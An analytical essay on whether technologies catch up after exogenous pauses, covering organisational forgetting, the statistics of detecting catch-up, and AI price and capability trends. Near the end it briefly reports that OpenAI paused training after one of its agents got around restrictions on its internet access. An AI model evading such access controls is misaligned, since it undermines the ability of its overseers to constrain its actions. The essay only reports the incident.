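Finding no clear case of overhang means little unless we know what overhang would have looked like in the data. Suppose a product's cost has been falling at a continuous rate of 10% a year and stands at 100 when an outside event stops all work on the product for five years. The illustrative figures below give the cost when production restarts under four explanations of why the cost had been falling.

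| What had lowered the cost | Calculation | Cost on reopening | Years behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | $100e^{-0.5}$ | 61 | 0 |
| Half inputs that keep improving, half the product's own production | $100e^{-0.25}$ | 78 | 2.5 |
| The product's own production alone | $100$ | 100 | 5 |
| The product's own production, with skills that decay when unused | – | Above 100 | More than 5 |

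If inputs had caused half the decline, better inputs could bring the cost down only to 78. If manufacturers needed a couple of years to redesign the product around them, the cost would fall by 22.5% a year for two years and then by 10% a year again. That would be catch-up growth due to overhang, but a search for complete returns to trend would miss it because the cost would get only halfway back to the old trend.

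### Do producers forget?

How far the cost could rise above 100 depends on how quickly an idle industry loses its skills. Argote, Beckman and Epple studied this in 1990 using American wartime shipbuilding and a model in which the stock of experience shrinks every month. Lafond and colleagues tried the same kind of model on wartime factories. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that draws on a book by Hidalgo, puts Argote, Beckman and Epple's estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that built nothing for a year would keep between 3% and 14% of its experience.

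Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same case using data he compiled from original records in the US National Archives, which let him account for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting, and possibly none. The essay gives his estimate as 3% to 6% a month and says that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, which is true only at 6%.

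The Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner, is a better case for studying forgetting because its annual output varied so much, from 4 to 42 aircraft. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) uses the direct labour hours for each of the 250 aircraft that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The hours fell to 226,000 for the 112th aircraft, about a sixth of what the first had taken, and then rose. An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well, with a learning rate of 30%, but fits the full series badly.

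When Benkard allowed experience to decay in his model of Lockheed's aircraft production, the sum of squared errors fell from 12.9 to 2.9. In his preferred model, Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year, and a doubling of the remaining experience lowered labour hours by 35% to 40%. He also found that experience carried over only partly to a later version with a shorter fuselage. He attributes the forgetting mostly to staff turnover. Under the union contract, senior workers could move into vacant jobs or displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so one change could put as many as ten people in unfamiliar positions.

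Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski dispute this reading of the TriStar data. According to Clement (2011) in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they found that the costs of the TriStar and another airliner, the MD-80, rose slightly around labour strikes and soon returned to normal. They then built a model that included parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demand for spare parts, and it explained the MD-80's costs without organisational forgetting. For the TriStar they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute, but forgetting again mattered much less. Benkard's own results partly support this criticism, since his estimate of forgetting fell when he allowed for the change of model. But managers kept working on the production line during the strikes, so the quick recoveries are weak evidence about what happens when everyone leaves for five years.

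The newer evidence is mostly about other kinds of loss. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. According to the Illinois News Bureau, forgetting affected 16% of the quality gains from repetition and 13% of those from deliberate improvement work. The study measured quality, not cost, and did not isolate complete stoppages. Broekema (2025) still describes organisational forgetting as an underdeveloped subject.

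An older laboratory experiment, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, did impose a complete break. Paid volunteers learned to assemble and dismantle a mechanical device and came back later. Among the 31 who produced usable data, the amount each had learned and the time away explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot. These were individuals without colleagues, manuals or machines to preserve what they knew, and their longest break was 114 days.

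The next table applies the published rates to the imaginary product. The calculation assumes that production alone had lowered the cost and that experience had been growing by 30% a year, so cost is proportional to experience to the power of minus one third.

| Monthly loss of experience | Source of the rate | Cost after a one-year pause | Cost after a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Thompson, lowest possibility | 100 | 100 |
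| 3% | Thompson, as the essay reports him | 113 | 184 |
| 4% | Benkard | 118 | 226 |
| 6% | Thompson, as the essay reports him | 128 | 345 |
| 15% | Argote and colleagues, low end | 192 | 2,580 |

The bottom right figure is absurd, since nobody would expect a factory that still has its drawings and tools to spend 26 times as much per unit. A constant monthly loss of knowledge may describe a slow year at a shipyard, but it can't be extended to a long closure, when the easily forgotten skills have gone and the written knowledge remains. None of these studies observed an industry restarting after a five-year stop.

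Even small losses of experience during a pause affect predictions of overhang. Suppose that half the decline in a product's cost came from improving inputs and half from production experience. Losing about 2.5% of experience a month would then cancel the gain from better inputs, however long the pause, and production would restart at the pre-pause cost of 100. Thompson's lowest estimate of the loss is below that rate and Benkard's is above it, so we can't tell from the evidence on forgetting whether the product would come back cheaper or more expensive.

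Forgetting can also look like overhang. At Benkard's rate of loss, the product whose cost depends only on production costs 226 when production resumes. If factories restart at their old output and expand at the old pace, the cost drops to 108 within a year and 88 within two. A graph would show a pause and then a steep fall, even though workers are only relearning what they knew and no input has improved. To avoid this mistake, a researcher has to compare the new costs with the level before the pause, not with the first cost after it. Record series don't show this loss, because a record can't get worse.

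### How many usable pauses there are

The two collections are poor places to look for any of these patterns. In the cost data, production rarely falls much, and Nagy and colleagues' rule against missing years tends to exclude complete stoppages. Many of the series are also too short. A fair test of a five-year pause might need at least 20 yearly values, including ten before the pause to establish a trend and five after it. Only 23 of the 66 series that Farmer and Lafond list are that long, and even those would be useful only if they contained a pause.

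The cost database also wasn't designed to record inputs. It includes a few, such as ethylene, the raw material for polyethylene, but it has no input series for most products. Without one, nobody can estimate what cost the improved inputs would have allowed, or measure overhang, even where a cost falls quickly after a stoppage.

Record series contain many flat stretches but little evidence of what caused them. The number of attempts each year would help distinguish outside causes from technical difficulty or lack of interest, but the collections seldom include it.

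Heninger's study for AI Impacts covered several hundred graphs, but only graphs with an exogenous pause can help show how often catch-up growth follows one. The sample size for that question is the number of exogenous pauses that ended and left comparable data from before and after. The table applies these conditions to the cases he and his readers discussed.

| Case | Outside cause | Restriction ended | Comparable data before and after |
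|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed record, 1906–1922 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Land speed record, 1939–1963 | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Alcohol under Prohibition | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Not examined |
| Nuclear power | Yes | No | Not yet possible |
| American warships | Yes | Yes | No |
| Optical fibre | No | – | Yes |
| Particle accelerators | Mostly no | – | Yes |

No case meets every condition. If we accept partial causes, there are two usable pauses, both from the same record, and one of them ended in partial catch-up. Some of the many pauses that Heninger saw end without catch-up may also have had outside causes, which would make them valuable evidence against catch-up. But he investigated causes only where he had already seen the pattern he was looking for. That is a sensible way to find an example, but it leaves out most of the failures, so it gives a poor estimate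 of how often catch-up follows a pause.

### The rule of three

Suppose that catch-up growth follows a proportion $p$ of exogenous pauses. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent pauses is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the evidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It is accurate for large samples but not for very small ones, where it can exceed 100%.

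| Independent pauses, none with catch-up | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 78% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

With two pauses and no catch-up after either, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of pauses followed by catch-up is 78%. Treating the 300 graphs as 300 tests would wrongly lower that limit to 1%. If the jet cars count as catch-up, one of the two pauses was followed by catch-up, and the one-sided 95% limits are about 3% and 97%, which rule out almost nothing.

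The pauses also have to be independent. A world war that halts ten industries exposes them all to the same labour shortages, government orders and postwar boom. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, ten such pauses contain about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. If none of the ten showed any catch-up, the limit would then be about 67% instead of 26%.

### Whether catch-up would stand out from the noise

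The rule of three assumes that researchers will recognise catch-up when it happens. In cost data they often won't, because costs fluctuate every year anyway. For a technology that improves at a rate $r$, the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their data gives a typical yearly volatility of

$$K = 0.02 + 0.76r.$$

A technology that improves by 10% a year ($r = 0.10$) therefore has a typical volatility of $K = 0.096$. If ordinary shocks to costs, such as changes in wages and raw material prices, continue through a pause of $L$ years, they will typically move the cost up or down by $K\sqrt{L}$. Inputs responsible for half the old progress lower the cost by $0.5rL$. Over a five-year pause, the inputs lower the cost by 0.25, which is barely more than the typical fluctuation of 0.21.

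The table shows what this means for a test of whether a product reopened at a lower cost than before, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. All the technologies are real except the typical one, but the pauses are hypothetical.

| Technology | Yearly improvement | Yearly volatility | Gain from inputs over five years | Noise over five years | Chance of detecting the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 9% |
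| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 18% |
| Typical technology | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 32% |
| Acrylic fibre | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 59% |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 75% |

Fast-moving technologies are usually also more volatile, which limits the benefit of choosing them. A pause is easier to detect in transistors because they were unusually steady for their speed. For the typical technology, the pause would have to last ten years for an even chance of detection and 23 years for an 80% chance. If shocks carry over from one year to the next as strongly as Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors suggest, those periods become about 19 and 43 years.

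These calculations may be too pessimistic. If costs don't change during a pause in production, only about one year's noise separates the last cost before the pause from the first one after it, and the chance of detection for the typical technology rises to 83%. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

Looking for a faster rate after reopening doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher has estimated the typical product's old rate of improvement from ten earlier changes, and the product restarts at 100 and then improves twice as fast. It takes about four years for the extra progress to exceed what noise would produce 5% of the time, or eight years if shocks carry over. At double speed, the product closes a five-year gap in five years, so if shocks carry over, the catch-up could be finished before the researcher could be confident it had started.

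Missed cases raise the upper limit on $p$. If researchers have a 32% chance of noticing each catch-up, finding none after ten independent pauses is compatible with catch-up following up to 81% of pauses. A much larger surge would be visible without a statistical test, as when jet cars added about 200 mph to the land speed record after it had barely moved in 16 years.

### Does a weak search still count against overhang as the default?

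Heninger's claim that overhang isn't the default result of a pause is modest enough that one could defend it without a large sample. Anyone who calls overhang the default is saying that it usually happens, so they should be able to point to cases. If dramatic rebounds were common, Heninger or one of the readers he asked for examples would probably have found a clean one.

How much weight this deserves depends on how many pauses catch-up could have followed. Suppose we compare a hypothesis that catch-up follows 90% of pauses with one that it follows 10%. If the two land speed pauses both count as failures, the evidence favours the 10% hypothesis by 81 to 1. If the jet cars count as a success, one success in two is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the evidence favours neither. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how we classify the jet cars. The chance of detecting catch-up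 also matters. If we had only a 32% chance of noticing each case, seeing none after two pauses would favour the 10% hypothesis by less than 2 to 1, instead of 81 to 1.

The defence is still right about one version of the claim, a full return to the old trend. That would require either that the inputs caused all the earlier progress or that people make up the missing work unusually fast. There is no reason to presume either, and the historical cases offer little support. A partial gain requires only that the inputs caused some of the progress, kept improving and remained available, and that their benefit outweighs the loss of skills, money and staff. Whether it does is an open question, and the search provides little evidence on it because a partial gain would rarely show up in the data.

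Heninger also forecasts that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. The reasons are plausible, but two pauses are too few to confirm the forecast.

### What a better dataset would contain

A better study would list interruptions before looking at what happened after them. Researchers could go through wars, embargoes, strikes, bans and factory closures, and include every technology that each one stopped. They could start from AI Impacts' list of technologies whose progress stopped, but would need to pick out the cases where an outside event caused the stop and work later resumed. The people who classify causes should see no data from after the restart, so that hindsight doesn't affect which cases are chosen.

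Each entry would need the following information.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When work stopped and when it was free to resume | Separates the pause from a slow recovery |
| Cause | Documents showing what stopped the work | Excludes technical difficulty |
| Output | Unit cost and, where possible, performance, for ten years before and five after | Establishes the old trend and the return |
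| Inputs | Cost and performance of the main inputs over the same years | Shows how much progress was available |
| Effort | Spending, staff or number of attempts each year | Separates better technology from a bigger budget |
| Comparison | A similar technology with the same inputs and no pause | Removes shocks that affected everyone |

The effort column would have settled much of the argument about American warships by showing how much of the wartime increase came from higher spending. Aircraft could serve as the comparison for record-breaking cars, since both used the new engines but the armed forces never stopped developing aircraft.

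Researchers should also define a pause and a recovery before they look at the results. A pause might mean that effort fell by at least 80% for at least two years. For the recovery, one simple measure is the share of the lost time that the technology regains,

$$C = 1 - \frac{D}{L},$$

where $L$ is the length of the pause and $D$ is how many years the technology is behind its old trend at a fixed date after reopening, say three years. A full return gives 1, a permanent delay equal to the pause gives 0, and a lasting loss of skills gives a negative number. The input series give a separate figure for the share that better inputs would have allowed. If $C$ starts below that share and climbs towards it, the technology is using up an overhang. If $C$ starts below zero and climbs only to zero, people are relearning old skills.

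Such a dataset needn't be enormous. If the typical technology's noise applies, five independent five-year pauses would give about an 80% chance of detecting an average gain from inputs as large as the one in the illustration. If shocks carry over from year to year, it would take eight. With two-year pauses, the requirements rise to 12 and 17. Showing that catch-up is rare would take more pauses, since even 30 without a single case would only limit its frequency to about 10%. Strikes and factory closures could supply many of the shorter pauses, and company records like Lockheed's contain the necessary detail, but a closed factory can hire people and copy methods from rivals that stayed open. A worldwide ban would leave no such rivals, so the few cases in which a whole technology stopped would need separate analysis.

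## How far the historical evidence carries over to AI

AI has both cost and record series. The price of reaching a fixed score on a test resembles a unit cost, and the best score so far is a record. But the AI price series would not have qualified for the Performance Curve Database, because they cover only about three years and have no matching production figures. Without production figures, they can be used to test a version of Moore's law but not Wright's law.

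### The price of a fixed capability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an AI price series compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, Epoch tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do about as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts this fall at roughly 725-fold, much steeper than the 47-fold fall that the average rate would produce in 18 months.

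Roodman and Bye say AI's price is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. These appear to be ratios of logarithmic rates. AI's 13-fold annual price fall is 2.56 a year in natural logarithms. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, which is 0.14 a year, or about one-eighteenth of AI's rate. Transistor prices fell by 0.50 a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, so AI's price has fallen about five times as fast.

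The comparison is between a few early years of AI and decades of other technologies. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the series for computing power ends in 2001 and that Epoch AI extrapolated the AI prices before 2023. Solar module prices also fell fastest in their early years. The decline in AI prices has already slowed, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% two years later, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*. Prices fall about 75-fold a year at the first rate and less than fivefold at the second, so extending the 13-fold average would probably overstate future falls.

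Farmer and Lafond's method gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty. Their line relating volatility to speed of improvement implies a yearly volatility of about 2 for a technology improving this fast. A one-year forecast based on three yearly changes would then have a standard deviation of nearly a factor of ten. The central forecast is a 13-fold fall, and the range within one standard deviation runs from a 1.3-fold to a 125-fold fall. No technology in their data improved nearly this fast, so the line may not hold here.

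### Price per token and price per task

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to use if it writes long answers, so the price per token and the price per task can move differently.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the posted price per token for a given level of capability changed over time. Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into one capability scale and used a regression to separate the effect of capability on price from the effect of the date. He also tracked each model's price, which hardly changed because companies usually release a better model at a similar price instead of cutting the price of the old one.

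| Source | What it prices | Period | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score | About 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score, using the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | A token from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

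The second row comes from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). They multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used, so their figure accounts for longer answers. The estimated rate of price decline nearly halved when they included models that were not the best value. It also varied with difficulty, and on GPQA Diamond prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

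The gap between the first and third rows comes partly from counting tokens instead of tasks, and partly because Zhu's main index describes prices across the market while Epoch AI follows the cheapest option. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper per token each year. The first version of his paper also included a result for the price per task, but he withdrew it because he could not tell from the data whether that price had risen or fallen. He had token counts from only one date, in summer 2026, and for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. His results therefore don't contradict the 13-fold figure.

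*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, shows that the price per task can fall by one measure and rise by another. On questions that both older and recent models answered correctly, the median cost of a correct answer fell from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents. For any one question, however, the typical cost of a correct answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply. Buyers benefit from that fall by switching to the cheapest model that is good enough, not by always using the newest one.

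The lowest cost of reaching a given score is a record rather than an industry average, so we should expect it to fall in steps. DonanımHaber reports that the cost of some tasks stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Even in Zhu's broader index, half of the fall came in two months, when new models entered the market, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Steps like these don't show that AI is an exception to the smooth trends in industrial costs.

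### Chess ratings and AlexNet

AI Impacts examined two historical AI records. *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers. The best rating rose fairly steadily from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. During that period, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's win, which people remember as a sudden breakthrough, shows that a famous threshold can fall in the middle of a steady trend.

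The best rating on the Swedish list jumped by four years' worth of progress in 2008. The association had moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Other rating lists also rose sharply without a change of hardware, so software caused part of the jump. The jump was bigger on the Swedish list than elsewhere, and the difference roughly matches the 120 or so points that the average program on that list gained. Because the association had kept its old computers, hardware progress had built up and then appeared in the ratings all at once. But programmers had never stopped work, so this isn't a case of overhang after a pause.

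AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet picture-labelling contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with at least 25% for every earlier entry. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it three years ahead of the trend in the error rate, four years ahead in its logarithm and six years ahead in its reciprocal. The trend is based on only two earlier contests, so nobody can say which measure is right.

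AlexNet could hardly have reached the ten-year threshold on the first measure. Its three-year lead implies that the error rate had been falling by a little over two percentage points a year. At that rate, even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead, so the absence of a ten-year jump is weak evidence about how important AlexNet was.

### A current series measured in years

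The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, avoids that ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The average rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 10 points a year. At that rate, the next 17 points would have taken about 20 months, but they took about 13, so GPT-6 Astra was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Even though this comparison skips all the models released in between, the lead is far below ten years.

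A faster trend accounts for most of those seven months. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Measured against the trend of 14 points a year, GPT-6 Astra was only about seven weeks ahead.

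As with book production, a faster trend can look like a discontinuity if measurements are far apart. If the index switched from 6 points a year to 14 and was next measured ten years later, the change would count as a 13-year discontinuity. Yearly measurements would instead show jumps of about 1.3 years each. A faster trend and a sudden jump both make old forecasts wrong, but a faster trend gives people time to notice.

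At the current pace, a model would have to beat the previous best by about 140 points to be ten years ahead of the trend, but the index rose by only 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. The result also depends on how far apart models are on the scale, not just their order. When Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks from his capability scale, the ranking of models hardly changed, but one version of his estimate of the yearly fall in price dropped from 0.89 to 0.38 log units.

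Bounded scores are worse because they can show jumps even when ability rises steadily. The table uses an invented test whose score depends on ability through the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of tasks solved, and ability rises by 2 units every year. The last column compares each score with a linear trend through the earlier scores.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain in percentage points | Years ahead of trend |
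|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.7% | – | – |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 4.1 | – |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 22.2 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 73.1% | 46.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 95.3% | 22.2 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 4.1 | −0.8 |

The score appears to jump in years 2 and 3 and then stall, although ability improves at a constant rate. If ability rose by 3 units a year, from −9 to −6 to −3, the last step would count as an 18-year discontinuity. An exponential trend would remove the false jump at the bottom of the scale but would later predict scores above 100%.

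Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive environments that humans can solve, have followed a similar path. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.5% for the best model when the test came out in March. The foundation later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the rise from 0.5% to 30.2% reflects a sudden gain in ability or steady progress through the hard part of the scale.

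The score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long tasks. In log-odds, the rise from 62.7% to 99.9% is larger than the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. The size of the jump therefore depends on which software the rules allow, just as the size of a jump in the land speed record depends on whether the rules require driven wheels.

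AI records can also rise because developers spend more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held cost constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. Redwood Research attributes rising costs per task to models completing longer tasks, and estimates that a model costs about 3% as much as a human on tasks where it succeeds half the time. Higher spending can therefore be good value, but a record that depends on it is weak evidence of better technology.

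### Why AI might be more prone to overhang

Computing power matters more to AI than engines do to most vehicles. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls the growth of computing power the key to AI progress. One reader of Heninger's study at AI Impacts argued that other technologies had shown no overhang because a lack of research into the technology itself held them back. The main limit on AI may be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

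Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* describes how a training run that starts later takes less time, because chips and algorithms have improved in the meantime. Suppose a run would take 12 months on today's chips and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year. If a ban delays the start by a year, the run takes eight months and finishes eight months late instead of 12. The developer has recovered a third of the lost time without spending more or improving its algorithms.

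How much overhang a longer pause would create depends on where progress comes from. The table gives three rough rates, in this order: the historical rate for computing implied by Roodman and Bye's comparison, Epoch AI's figure for training costs, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the efficiency of running models, which may differ from the efficiency of training them.

| Source of progress | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Effect of a ban on AI development |
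|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing power | 1.5-fold | 8-fold | Continues if chip makers keep investing |
| Higher spending on training | 3.5-fold | 525-fold | Stops, but could resume at a higher level |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 243-fold | Mostly stops |

Cheaper computing power contributes about 15% of total progress, measured in logarithms. If it alone continued through a five-year pause, developers could recover about nine months of the missing progress as soon as the pause ended. If they could also immediately spend as much as they would have without the pause, they could recover about three years. The size of the overhang therefore depends more on how much developers can spend than on chip design.

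It is hard to imagine spending returning fully to its old trend after a five-year pause. On that trend, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $525 billion in five years, though the trend might well have broken even without a ban. The extra money would be easier to find after a pause of about a year.

Estimates of the overhang will be wrong if they attribute every fall in AI's cost to better inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if computing costs fell fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But it says such price falls also reflect better algorithms, competition and more efficient ways of running models, which a ban on AI development could slow or stop. After five years of fourfold falls, a dollar would buy about 1,000 times as much, compared with about eight times as much from improvements in computing power alone.

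### Why AI might be less prone to overhang

Heninger objected that AI developers buy so many chips that pausing their work would slow chip progress too. Recent sales strengthen this objection. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports that data centres brought in $89 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or about 93%. Some of those chips are used for other work, and one company is not the whole industry. But Nvidia could hardly keep up its present spending on new designs if most of these customers stopped buying. Heninger also noted in his AI Impacts study that Google's specialised AI chips, called TPUs, have no other market.

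The objection is weaker if a ban covers developing new models but lets people use existing ones. Running those models also takes chips, and if they do some work for 3% of the human cost, demand for them could keep growing. Chip makers would then lose the training orders but keep much of their revenue. A ban that also restricted the use of AI would slow the chip industry far more.

In Gan's model of a pause, the delay depends on how fast a developer's computing power grows. The model assumes that it quadruples every year, and in the earlier example a developer that paused for 12 months finished 5 months late. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the developer's computing power grew at that rate, it would finish almost 7 months late. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, as it might with a fixed budget, the developer would finish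 9 months late. In every case the developer would make up some of the lost time, provided that its staff and skills survived the pause.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models the company meant to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

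These pauses were too short to test for overhang. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises 14 points a year, so two weeks of progress is about half a point. Two editions of Epoch AI's tables differ by almost that much for a single model, listing OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one and 142.7 in the other. Computing power would have become less than 2% cheaper in two weeks. Zhu's price index went seven months without falling even without such a pause, so a short flat stretch followed by a drop would not be unusual.

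The pauses also covered only part of the work. Researchers could keep improving algorithms and preparing the next run, so a quick recovery might show only that they had kept working. The causes were not clearly exogenous either. The Press Trust of India reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI began a wider pause in September after one of its agents got around restrictions on its internet access. A pause to fix a fault in the technology is more like the pause in optical fibre than a ban.

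The September pause could become more informative if it lasts, because it covers most work on OpenAI's most capable models while competitors continue. Researchers could then compare OpenAI with those competitors, but they would need to account for anything OpenAI learned from them and for how much related work OpenAI kept going.
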